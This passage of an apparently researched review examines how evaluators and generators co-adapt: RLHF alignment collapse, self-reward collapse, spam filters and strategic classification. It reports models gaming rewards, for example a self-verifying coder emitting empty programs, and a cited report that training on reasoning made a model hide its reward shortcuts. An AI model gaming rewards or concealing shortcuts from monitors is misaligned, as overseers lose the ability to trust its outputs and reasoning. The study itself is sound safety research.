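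Other methods put the memory inside the training loop. *Training GANs with Centripetal Acceleration* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2019) corrects each step using the change in the gradient since the previous step. When the parameters move in a circle, that change points towards the centre. In the one-parameter game with h = 0.1, the simplest version of this correction reduces the distance from equilibrium to about 60% of its starting value in a hundred steps, while plain training increases it to 164%.

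Memory can also consist of old opponents. In fictitious self-play, a learner trains against an even mix of all its opponent's past versions, so a defence that stopped an old strategy stays useful. The same was true for the discriminators that Olsson and colleagues trained against past generators. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes, however, that the learner spends much of its time on opponents too weak to teach it anything. A prioritised version picks harder opponents more often, for example in proportion to (1 − x)², where x is the learner's win rate against that opponent. An opponent it beats half the time then comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

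### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured how much this kind of memory reduces cycling. They used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. In each round, the language model repeatedly rewrote programs to find one that did well against earlier champions, and the best became the next champion. The researchers varied how many past champions each new program had to face and counted the rings, which are sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Raising the number of past champions from one to ten cut the number of rings by 77%.

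The count shows that rings became rarer among the champions, but not how often a run actually cycled through one. Showing that would require evidence that the programs returned to earlier strategies.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the champions on 317 human-written programs that had not been used to evolve them. Average performance rose over the rounds at every memory length, even when a new program faced only the latest champion, so a contest can contain many rings and still make progress. (Every search began with the code of all the earlier champions, so even the shortest setting had some memory.) Programs evolved against one fixed opponent were much less general. The researchers evolved one such specialist for each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the specialists beat or tied with 96% of the human programs, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 28%.

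Some of the results suggest settling rather than cycling. Across 96 separate runs, the champions came to behave more alike although their code did not, as if many different programs were approaching one general style of play. This convergence was weak, however, and the fitted curve implies that completing it would take an exponential number of rounds. Within a single run, the champions' behaviour also changed less and less, but this is partly built into the design, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition than the one before.

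There is also evidence of steady progress when attacking and defending language models train against each other. In *GPT-Red* (2026), later attackers did better against nearly all the saved defenders.

A long archive of old opponents isn't always the best kind of memory. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compared four methods over 40 runs, in which simulated robots evolved to chase or evade one another. Three methods drew opponents from an archive of past champions, and all three improved the robots in the long run, but with periods in which they got worse. The fourth had no archive and instead kept 80 robots on each side. It trained ten at a time against ten strong opponents, and let the trained robots replace weaker ones only if they did better against all 80 opponents, including those they had not trained on.

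Only this fourth method produced improvement in every phase. When champions from all the methods competed, its predators averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.28 to 0.42 for the others, and its prey averaged 0.72, against 0.51 to 0.61. This suggests that an evaluator's owners could benefit from keeping some known exploits out of retraining and using them to check each new version.

### A pool of old answers

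In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) added memory to a method for training small "student" language models to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5 Chat, using only its written answers. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's, and its score serves as the student's reward. Usually, the student answers used to train the discriminator come only from the latest version of the student. If a fault is rare in those answers, it drops out of the discriminator's training, even though the student could easily return to it.

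Ma and colleagues filled half of each training batch with comparisons drawn from a pool of the 4,096 most recent ones, which covers about 16 training steps. Only the discriminator trained on the old answers in this pool, while the student continued to learn from its own new answers.

They prove that the ideal discriminator scores an answer by the logarithm of a ratio: the teacher's probability of writing it, divided by its probability among the student answers in the discriminator's training data. In their example, answers come in two kinds, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time and the current student only 20%. A discriminator trained on the current student alone scores A above B by

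log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

Suppose that recent students wrote A half the time. If half of the student answers come from the pool, A makes up 35% of them and B 65%, and the gap becomes

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01

The student still earns more for A, but a temporary swing towards B no longer causes such a large correction. The slope penalty in the one-parameter game has a similar effect.

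According to each of three AI judges, two student models trained with the pool did better on all four test sets than those trained without it, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. The discriminator was also steadier. Ma and colleagues checked its accuracy on fresh answers before each of 748 updates, and it fell below chance once with the pool, compared with six times without it. When accuracy is below chance, the discriminator prefers the student's answers to the teacher's more often than not, as one would expect just after the student has found a new weakness.

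The effects are modest. The count of dips comes from a single run, and even without the pool there were only six dips in 748 checks, which is under 1%. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 89.4% to 90.3%. The dips also don't show that the student was returning to old faults, since a new fault would look the same. A pool that covers 16 steps also can't protect against a trick that returns after 100 steps.

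### When memory causes overshooting

A longer pool would have its own drawback, because older answers can bias the discriminator's scores. Suppose the student now writes A 80% of the time, as the teacher does. A discriminator trained on fresh answers gives A and B the same score, so the student has no reason to change. But if half of the student answers come from a pool in which A and B are equally common, A makes up 65% of the total. By the same formula, the discriminator then scores A about 0.77 higher than B and pushes the student past its target. Ma and colleagues prove that a pool makes the reward more accurate only if the noise it removes exceeds the bias it adds.

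Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, show how serious overshooting can be. They studied a family of standard learning rules that choose between options by their total past performance. If one option did well for a long time, the learner keeps choosing it after the opponent has adapted, because a few bad rounds barely change the total. The two learners therefore overshoot the equilibrium and circle back in loops that shrink very slowly. Cai and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, there is a game with only two options per side in which the learners are still far from equilibrium at the end. A rule that forgets past results faster, and is closely related to Peng and colleagues' correction, spirals in much sooner.

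Under both kinds of rule, the average over all rounds quickly approaches the equilibrium. But a company normally deploys the current version of its evaluator, not the average. That version therefore needs enough memory to keep old defences working, but not so much that it responds to a generator that no longer exists.

### Why open contests may keep cycling

In joint training, one team decides how much each side retains from earlier rounds, but nobody has that control in an open contest. An email provider can store the spam it has received, but not the software or people that produced it, so it can't find out in advance how spammers would respond to a new filter. It also can't make spammers forget old tricks. A spammer can easily keep a list of them and try one again every few months, and a malware author can do the same with old code.

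The provider loses more by remembering old tricks, because the rules that stop them also block legitimate mail. Suppose a filter has 20 rules, each of which stops one trick and wrongly blocks 0.2% of legitimate mail. If the errors don't overlap, the filter blocks 4% of legitimate mail. When half of the tricks have not appeared for a year, dropping their rules would cut the loss to 2%, which may look like an obvious improvement, but it would also make those ten tricks worth using again. On this view, old tricks come back because each side is responding sensibly to the other, and better learning algorithms won't stop them from returning.

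The argument is convincing where defences are hard to maintain or conflict with one another. It is weaker where an evaluator can easily keep all its old defences at once. Whatever the generator had retained from earlier rounds would then make no difference, and it would have to find something new, so the contest would no longer be a cycle.

Endless cycling also doesn't make an evaluator useless. In the invented ring of tricks and patches, a trick gets a poor answer a high score 90% of the time until the right patch arrives, and 10% of the time afterwards. If the policy changes its trick every ten days, an average of 26% of poor answers get a high score when each patch takes two days, and 74% when each patch takes eight.

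## The case that the evaluator loses validity

Owners retrain an evaluator to keep it valid on the generator's current outputs. But those outputs then determine what the evaluator learns, and some researchers expect this to make it worse. Wang and colleagues argue that an evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so it will give some good and bad outputs, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. If the generator stops writing valid proofs, the next round of data will contain none from which the evaluator could learn the difference.

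### How a policy steers the next reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan turn this concern into a mathematical argument in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They treat repeated retraining as a Stackelberg game in which the policy moves first and the owners then refit the reward model to labels on the policy's outputs. Let θ be the policy's settings, φ the reward model's settings, and J(θ, φ) the training objective, which is the average score minus the KL penalty. The best φ depends on the outputs used for fitting, so write it as φ*(θ). By the chain rule, a small change in the policy affects the objective in two ways:

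full gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the usual one, and gives the change in the objective if the reward model stays the same. The second, the steering term, covers how the policy's new outputs will change the next reward model and therefore the scores. Standard training computes only the first term, even when the owners are about to retrain the reward model.

The steering term acts as a correction to each answer's score. It estimates how the policy's average score would change if the next reward model were trained on slightly more answers like that one. When the current reward model overrates an answer, accurate labels will lower its score, so the correction is usually negative. A policy trained on the full gradient would therefore avoid answers whose high scores would fall after retraining. Without the correction, the policy can move towards answers that the reward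 model overrates, and retraining on those answers can strengthen the same errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse".

### A reward model that scores every output correctly

An invented example shows how retraining could fail even with perfect labels. Suppose answers differ only in one feature, y, such as length, and the true utility of an answer is 4y − y². Utility peaks at 4 when y = 2 and falls to 0 at y = 4. The reward model can only give scores of the form wy. In each round, all the policy's answers have the same y, and the owners refit w so that wy equals the true utility, which gives w = 4 − y.

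After each refit, the reward model scores the current output exactly right. But the policy also uses w to decide which way to move, and w stays positive until y reaches 4. The policy therefore goes past the best point and stops where utility is 0. The full gradient allows for the fact that w falls as y rises. The score after refitting is (4 − y)y, and its slope is

(4 − y) − y = 4 − 2y

Here 4 − y is the usual term and −y is the steering term. The slope is zero at y = 2, so the policy stops at the best point. In this table, the policy starts at y = 1 and moves by a quarter of the gradient each round.

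| Round | y, usual gradient | True utility | y, full gradient | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 3.94 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 3.90 | 1.75 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 2.90 | 1.94 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 3.70 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 3.97 | 0.12 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

With the usual gradient, utility rises and then falls, much as Gao and colleagues found with a frozen reward model. Within each round, however, the score rises steadily. In the third round, for example, the policy moves from y = 2.31 to 2.73, which raises its score from 3.90 to 4.61. The refit then cuts the score to 3.46. A team that watched only the scores within each round would miss the decline, but would notice it by comparing scores from one refit to the next.

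The loss of validity shows up when the reward model compares answers. As long as w is positive, it gives the higher score to the answer with the larger y. This ranking is correct for any two answers below 2 and wrong for any two between 2 and 4. The reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers close to the policy's own therefore drops from 100% to 0%, even though it scores the current output perfectly after every refit.

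A reward model that could learn the local slope would avoid the problem. Suppose its scores have the form wy + b, and some of the policy's answers are at y = 2.9 and others at y = 3.1. Their true utilities are 3.19 and 2.79, so the line through these two points has a slope of −2, which sends the policy back towards 2. The simpler model, fitted to the same answers, scores them 2.88 and 3.08, which puts them in the wrong order.

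The labels also have to be accurate, because the full gradient leads to the maximum of whatever the labels measure. The steering term can only protect against errors that retraining would correct. If raters overrate every answer by 2y, the labels follow 6y − y² and the full gradient stops at y = 3, where the true utility is 3. The usual gradient ends at y = 6, where the true utility is −12.

The process eventually settles at y = 4, where w is 0, so neither side changes further. This point is stable in the sense Perdomo and colleagues describe, but it is a bad outcome. Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear reward model with many features. Under certain conditions, the policy moves along a fixed line, passes the best point on it, and converges to a worse one. Their theory therefore predicts that validity falls for a while and then stays low.

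### Simulations of the collapse

Gauthier and colleagues also simulated the process with a small neural network as the reward model. Each output was a list of ten numbers, and true utility had a single sharp peak. The reward model had two layers of 32 units and was trained on the 50 most recent outputs. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training first approached the peak and then drifted away from it, while training with a simplified steering correction ended close to it. The pattern held across five random seeds. But the correction used the true utility, which a real developer wouldn't know, so the simulation is better evidence for their account of the problem than for the correction.

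The size of the reward model made a large difference. With 256 units in each layer, standard training largely avoided the collapse, as the invented example would suggest. Raising the number of old outputs kept from 1 to 500 brought no consistent improvement. Standard training did approach the peak when every output since the start was kept, which at five new outputs per round came to about 20,000 by the end.

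The proof assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. The researchers tested this assumption at 81 checkpoints during a simulated run, and it was false at all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to their simulation, let alone to a large language model. However, at most of these checkpoints, the simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula's correction.

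### A test with a small language model

The last experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human raters and favored answers to which it assigned higher probability. Gauthier and colleagues then gave the trained policies the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and had an AI judge compare the answers.

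The steering correction was tried in two versions. The first asked the stand-in rater about all eight answers and marked down those that the reward model overrated. It beat standard training in 63.2% of comparisons, excluding ties (440 wins, 256 losses and 121 ties). The second estimated the reward model's errors from the model's latest update, without consulting the rater when choosing an answer. It assumed that the model had been overrating any answer whose standing had just fallen. This version won 54.6% of comparisons, again excluding ties (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties).

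The second result is the fairer test, because the first version had information that standard training lacked. But its lead was only 41 of 817 questions. Each method had a single training run, and only the last layer of the reward model was trainable. The stand-in rater judged probability, while the final test measured truthfulness. Caution may also explain part of the first version's success, since the judge was instructed to punish confident falsehoods. In one example, that version said it had no information on a question whose answer was the United Arab Emirates. The comparisons included only trained models, so they don't show that standard training made the model less truthful than it was at the start.

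### Rewards from the model's own majority answer

In all these experiments, the reward model received new labels from outside in every round. How well fresh human labels protect larger systems is a separate empirical question. Some training methods, however, use no labels. A common one has a language model answer the same problem several times and rewards the attempts that match the most frequent answer, so the evaluator is a vote among the generator's own outputs.

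This often works at first. But Ding (2026) explains in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that prolonged training tends to push the reward to its maximum while accuracy falls, and in the extreme the model gives the same answer to every problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn this reward by answering "0" to every maths problem.

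Ding starts with a single problem that has two possible answers. If the model gives the first answer with probability p and votes among three attempts, the average push towards that answer is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above ½ and negative when it is below, so training strengthens whichever answer is already more common. If the model gets a problem right 60% of the time, its accuracy on that problem moves towards 100%, while an accuracy of 40% moves towards 0%. Overall accuracy can therefore improve early on if the correct answer starts out as the more common one on most problems.

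This doesn't explain why every problem would end up with the same answer, or why He and colleagues, whom Ding cites, found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Ding's explanation is that all the problems share the model's parameters. Suppose chance gives the model a slight preference for "0". On every problem where the model is still undecided, "0" then wins the vote a little more often, and the reward strengthens the preference. Parameters that affect only one problem are trained by that problem alone, which makes up a smaller share of training as the number of problems grows. All the problems train the shared preference, so adding more doesn't slow its growth. The outcome depends on whether the model becomes confident on individual problems before the shared preference dominates.

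In Ding's model, collapse begins at roughly this number of problems:

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F*/F))

Here δ is the initial size of the shared preference, λ is how strongly it affects each problem, F is the push at the starting level of confidence, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096, which occurs at p = 0.79. With the invented values λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, collapse begins at about 660 problems if the model starts out giving its favourite answer 60% of the time, and at about 3,400 if it starts at 70%. If it starts above 79%, a small shared preference fades, and collapse doesn't occur with any number of problems.

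Ding tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse also grew with the number of problems and with the model's initial uncertainty. The numerical predictions ranked training runs by risk, but they underestimated collapse and were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

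### Can more variety prevent the collapse?

One possible remedy is to reward the model for keeping its answers varied. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong this incentive must be on a single problem. In one version of the model, each answer's reward is the probability that another attempt would agree with it, and a second term pulls the model towards using all n possible answers equally. If this pull is weaker than 1/n, training almost always ends with one dominant answer. If it is stronger than n/(4(n − 1)), the answers always become evenly spread. In between, the result depends on the starting point.

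With ten possible answers, these limits are 0.10 and 0.28. If the leading answer starts at 30% and the other nine are equally common, a strength just over 0.23 prevents collapse. Once the leading answer reaches 50%, the strength must exceed 0.28, so collapse is easiest to prevent early in training.

But an incentive that treats all answers alike doesn't change which answer is most common, so it can keep the correct answer among the attempts but can't correct a wrong majority. When Hwang and Hwang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct. But it lowered the chance that a single attempt was correct, compared with training without the bonus. The extra variety is therefore mainly useful if something else can pick out the right answer.

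Ding also found that a bonus for varying answers across the whole batch stopped the Transformer from giving every problem the same answer, but the instability moved to another pattern that the problems shared, and accuracy still suffered.

### A self-reward that matched labelled training

Zhang and colleagues provide the best counterexample among these studies. Their reward depends on the reasoning as well as the final answer. After each step of a solution, they measure the probability the model assigns to each final answer its attempts have produced. In correct solutions, the solution's own final answer tends to become the most probable early and remain so, while in incorrect ones the most probable answer changes more often and settles later. The reward is higher for solutions that settle early and stay consistent, and it includes a bonus for exploring less likely steps.

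On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.2% after this training and 51.8% after a standard method that used the correct answers. A Qwen model of the same size scored 68.2%, higher than with the standard method. So an evaluator can sometimes work without outside labels, at least for a while, if the model already contains a signal that correlates with correctness. These scores don't show how long the signal would last under further training. A policy could in principle learn to commit to an answer early whether or not it is right, and the reward would then no longer track accuracy.

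### When the generator makes the verifier's job easier

The loop can be even tighter when a single model both writes solutions and checks them. *V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026) trained such a model on programming problems. The model earned one reward for writing programs that passed a set of tests and another for correctly judging whether its own programs would pass.

Singh and colleagues describe two ways such training can go wrong. In the "Empty Solution Loop", the model starts to produce empty or obviously wrong programs. If every attempt at a hard problem would fail anyway, an empty program does not lower the first reward, and it is very easy to judge, so the second reward is high. The verifier's accuracy then looks excellent because the generator no longer produces real attempts. To prevent this, they trained the verifier only on pairs in which at least one program had passed the tests.

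The other failure, "Safe Bet Collapse", affects the verifier directly. The verifier scores each program between 0 and 1, and a simple reward would be 1 minus the score's distance from the truth. Always answering 0.5 would then earn 0.5, and guessing 0 or 1 at random would earn the same on average. A verifier that can't yet tell good programs from bad ones would therefore gain nothing by choosing 0 or 1 over 0.5. To prevent this, the researchers gave no reward unless the score was within 0.2 of the truth, so an answer of 0.5 earns nothing, while random guesses still earn 0.5 on average.

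With these two rules, training both abilities together raised the share of problems that the model solved on its first attempt by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points over ordinary training on three programming benchmarks. A verifier that learned from the model's current programs also did better than one that learned from programs the model had written before training. This is evidence against the idea that co-adaptation always weakens an evaluator, but both rewards depended on running the programs, a check that neither the generator nor the verifier could influence.

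A generator can also make an evaluator less useful by removing the evidence the evaluator relies on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes this happening in a small experimental run in which training acted on the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with taking shortcuts to the reward became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

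## The case that costs and outside evidence decide

Co-adaptation may have no typical outcome. On this view, the same two learning systems could settle, cycle or lose validity, depending on how much each side loses by changing, which side adapts last, and how much information reaches the evaluator from outside the loop. For example, a language model in training loses almost nothing by padding an answer, while a spammer who removes the link from a message may lose any chance of a sale.

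### A spam filter and its adversary

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) turned this idea into a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, and it loses at least ten times as much by blocking a legitimate message as by letting spam through. Adversary gains when a bad item passes, but loses something for every feature it changes.

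The filter in their experiments uses naive Bayes, a simple method that gives each word a score. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Adversary finds the lowest-cost changes that bring the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

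Suppose Adversary gains 20 if a message is delivered and loses 1 for each innocent word it adds, and each added word lowers the message's total by 0.5 (the 0.5 is invented). A message 6 over the threshold needs 12 extra words, so Adversary disguises it. A message 11 over needs 22, so Adversary sends it unchanged and the filter blocks it.

Classifier can account for Adversary's changes. For each incoming message, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that Adversary would have turned into it. It includes the message's own probability as spam only if Adversary would have sent it unaltered. It then compares this total with the probability of seeing the same message in legitimate mail.

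Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message cost ten times as much as missing a spam:

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the plain filter | Spam missed by the filter that anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words at a fixed cost each | 481 | 93 |
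| Adds words at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The plain filter also blocked two legitimate messages, while the anticipating filter blocked one in the synonym test and none in the others. The anticipating filter makes fewer of these mistakes because the spammer would have disguised most spam, so a message that still looks like ordinary spam is probably legitimate. But a spammer who stopped disguising messages could therefore get many of them past this filter. It is the best filter only against the opponent it was designed for. In this experiment, its designers knew the spammer's exact costs, and the spammer was still responding to the plain filter.

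When the two sides kept adapting, they never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. Once the spammer adds innocent words, they become common in spam and stop looking innocent. The spammer then drops them, they look innocent again, and two rounds later the spammer is back to using them. The anticipating filter still did much better than the plain one in every round. Dalvi and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium always exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible. So the same basic game can have a stable solution or cycle, depending on the costs and how the players learn.

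### When sending stops paying

Dalvi and colleagues take the amount of spam as given, but a spammer can also stop sending. In an invented example, a delivered message earns 2 cents on average and each attempt costs 0.05 cents. Sending is profitable if more than 0.05/2, or 2.5%, of messages get through. If the cost of an attempt halves, so does this threshold, and the filter has to stop more than 98.75% of spam, instead of 97.5%, to make sending unprofitable.

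If a disguise makes a message less persuasive, each delivered message earns less. Suppose 1% of plain messages get through and earn 2 cents each, while 4% of disguised ones get through and earn 1 cent each. An attempt then brings in 0.02 cents without the disguise and 0.04 cents with it. Both are less than the cost of 0.05 cents, so the spammer quits even though the disguise quadruples the delivery rate. If an attempt costs 0.025 cents, the disguised campaign becomes profitable.

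The two sides also have very different amounts at stake. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Defenders can therefore have good reason to spend far more than spammers earn.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, looked for the point at which neither side gains by changing its strategy. In their example, a detector flags a computer as infected if it sends more emails than a set limit. The attacker can send fewer emails, but would earn almost nothing by sending very few. The detector's owners can lower the limit, but eventually they would flag too many healthy computers. The contest ends when the attacker sends the most profitable number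 of emails and the owners would lose more from false alarms than they would gain by lowering the limit further.

Their simulations show how large the penalty for disguising an item has to be to deter attackers. Each item had one measured feature, which averaged 5 for good items and 1 for bad ones. Without disguise, the best classifier got only 0.22% of items wrong. When the attacker could shift the feature for free, even a reoptimised classifier let through a large share of the bad items. A bad item that got through earned 1, minus a penalty for each unit of shift. The attacker's gain fell close to zero once the penalty reached about 0.2 per unit, when moving a typical bad item from 1 to 5 would use up 80% of its value. As the penalty rose further, the attacker disguised items less and the error rate fell sharply, until further increases made little difference.

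This matters when choosing what an evaluator should measure. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found that features effective at first may be of little use in the long run, so they recommend comparing features by how well they work at equilibrium.

### Planning for the reaction

Owners can also allow for gaming before they deploy an evaluator. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a "Jury" that publishes a rule and a "Contestant" who may then change his features at a cost. In its opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better. If the school uses the number of books to decide admissions, parents can buy books that no one reads.

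Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants families who already own more than 100 books, and that every family values admission at the price of 50 books. If the published minimum is 100, every family with more than 50 books gets in. If it is 150, only families with more than 100 books find it worthwhile to buy the rest, so the school admits exactly the families it wanted.

Hardt and colleagues prove that such a shifted threshold is close to the best rule when the cost of a change depends only on one value assigned to the starting point and another assigned to the end point. For more general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes the general problem as intractable.

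They also tested their method on 7,076 real short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and simulated how spammers would react. They assigned low costs to changes such as writing more words, and higher costs to changes that would lose the spammer revenue, such as removing a link. With even a small amount of simulated gaming, the method was more accurate than a standard classifier, and it kept this advantage when the assumed costs were substantially wrong. Mixing the two classifiers often worked better still.

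*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment in which an app recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. The researchers first paid participants to change particular habits, to measure how hard each one was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to change than measures of variability. The researchers then offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to people whose phone use made the app classify them as, for example, high earners. Telling participants how the app's classification rule worked reduced accuracy by 23% on average for standard rules, and by about 8% for rules designed to account for how hard each habit was to change.

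Companies more often keep the rule secret and retrain it from time to time. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining sometimes performed poorly and converged slowly or not at all. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy robust either, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the verdicts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models a contestant who estimates a hidden rule from examples.

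Planning for the reaction has drawbacks. In the book example, a family with 101 books always deserved a place, but now has to buy 49 more. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, argue that stricter rules of this kind benefit the institution at the expense of the people it judges. The example also assumes that all families react perfectly, so that one with 101 books buys 49 and one with 100 buys none. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that real data often don't show such sudden jumps, and that rules designed for perfectly informed opponents can be brittle. This is a fair criticism of models of people, but software that can test thousands of variants may come closer to reacting perfectly.

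### Who moves last

The Jury commits to its rule and the Contestant reacts, so this is a Stackelberg game with the evaluator as leader. Brückner and Scheffer use the same order for spam filtering in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues reverse the order, so the attacker chooses a disguise first and the classifier's owners respond.

If neither side sees the other's choice in advance, the result depends on which evaluators are available. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) restrict the filter to certain standard forms and find conditions under which exactly one Nash equilibrium exists. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio allow any classifier and conclude that the defender must randomise, because if the defender always flagged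 attacks above a certain value, the attacker would stay just below it.

At equilibrium, the defender picks at random among several such limits, so more valuable attacks are more likely to be caught. If the attacker loses 10 when caught and gains 2 more from one attack than from another, the defender has to catch the more valuable attack 20 percentage points more often, or the attacker would always prefer it. The attacker copies the pattern of normal behaviour, but only within the range that gives it the highest payoff. An observer would see both sides constantly changing what they do, although neither could gain by changing the probabilities it uses to choose.

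When both sides keep adapting, the slower one is in effect the leader, because it has to allow for the other's response. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, compare a spam filter left unchanged for months with one retrained every couple of hours, while spammers adapt once a week. Spammers facing the slow filter should send whatever gets past it today, while those facing the fast one should choose messages that will still do well after it has been retrained. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the evaluator's owners can reach the Stackelberg equilibrium with either side as leader by choosing how often to update.

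Moving last is never a disadvantage when one side's gain is the other's loss. More surprisingly, both sides can prefer that the evaluator moves last even when their interests partly overlap. In one of their models, applicants can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise a predicted score. If the evaluator commits first, they use the full 2 units. If the evaluator responds quickly, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make it rely less on those features. With the true weights scaled to 1, the evaluator's avoidable error falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the applicants' gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5. (The model has no constant term, which would let the evaluator simply subtract a shift that everyone makes, so the exact numbers mean little.)

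### Evidence that the generator can't produce

Outside evidence can correct an evaluator's labels, and it can also make faking more expensive. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues discuss loan applicants who falsely claim to own a home. A learned model can only detect patterns that tend to accompany false claims, and applicants can learn to avoid those patterns. If the lender checks ownership, the lie becomes risky. Suppose, for illustration, that an unchecked lie gains the applicant $100 and that getting caught costs $400. If the lender checks one claim in five, the expected gain (80% of $100) equals the expected loss (20% of $400), so lying loses money on average when the lender checks more often than that.

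The lender doesn't have to check every application, and the check doesn't become less accurate as applicants learn how the model works. Executed tests served the same purpose in the programming experiments by Singh and colleagues, and signed records of origin could do so for images. The protection lasts only as long as the evidence is hard to forge.

### If AI speeds up both sides

The obvious objection is that AI is removing the costs this view depends on. In the spam experiment, every changed word cost the spammer something, but a language model can rewrite a whole message for almost nothing. It can also get past a new filter sooner.

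In another invented example, a generator takes *a* days to defeat an evaluator, and the owners then take *b* days to retrain it. The evaluator is valid for *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time, which is 80% when *a* is 20 and *b* is 5. If AI cuts the generator's time to 2 days, that share falls to 29%.

But the evaluator's owners have AI too. Zrnic and colleagues note that online platforms have enough data and computing power to react almost instantly. If retraining also becomes ten times faster, the evaluator is again valid 80% of the time, because that share depends only on how fast the evaluator is retrained relative to how fast generators adapt.

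The reply is sound only if AI speeds up every part of retraining. Suppose that one of the five days goes to waiting for new labels, such as users' reports, and that AI can't shorten this wait:

| Change | Days to defeat the evaluator | Days to retrain it | Share of time valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Generator 10 times faster | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| Both 10 times faster, including labels | 2 | 0.5 | 80% |
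| Both 10 times faster, except labels | 2 | 1.4 | 59% |
| Both 100 times faster, except labels | 0.2 | 1.04 | 16% |

The wait also affects whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose defeating the evaluator costs $3,000 and earns $1,000 a day until the owners have retrained it. If retraining takes five days, the attacker makes $2,000. If it takes two, the attacker loses $1,000. But if AI reduces the cost to $300, the owners would have to retrain within about seven hours to make the attack unprofitable, which they can't do if the labels take a day to arrive.

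## Does retraining a reward model stop it being exploited?

A company that trains its own language model controls both the policy and the reward model, so it can retrain the reward model whenever it has new labels. In experiments so far, retraining has usually delayed exploitation and made it less severe, but hasn't ended it.

### Training against a frozen evaluator

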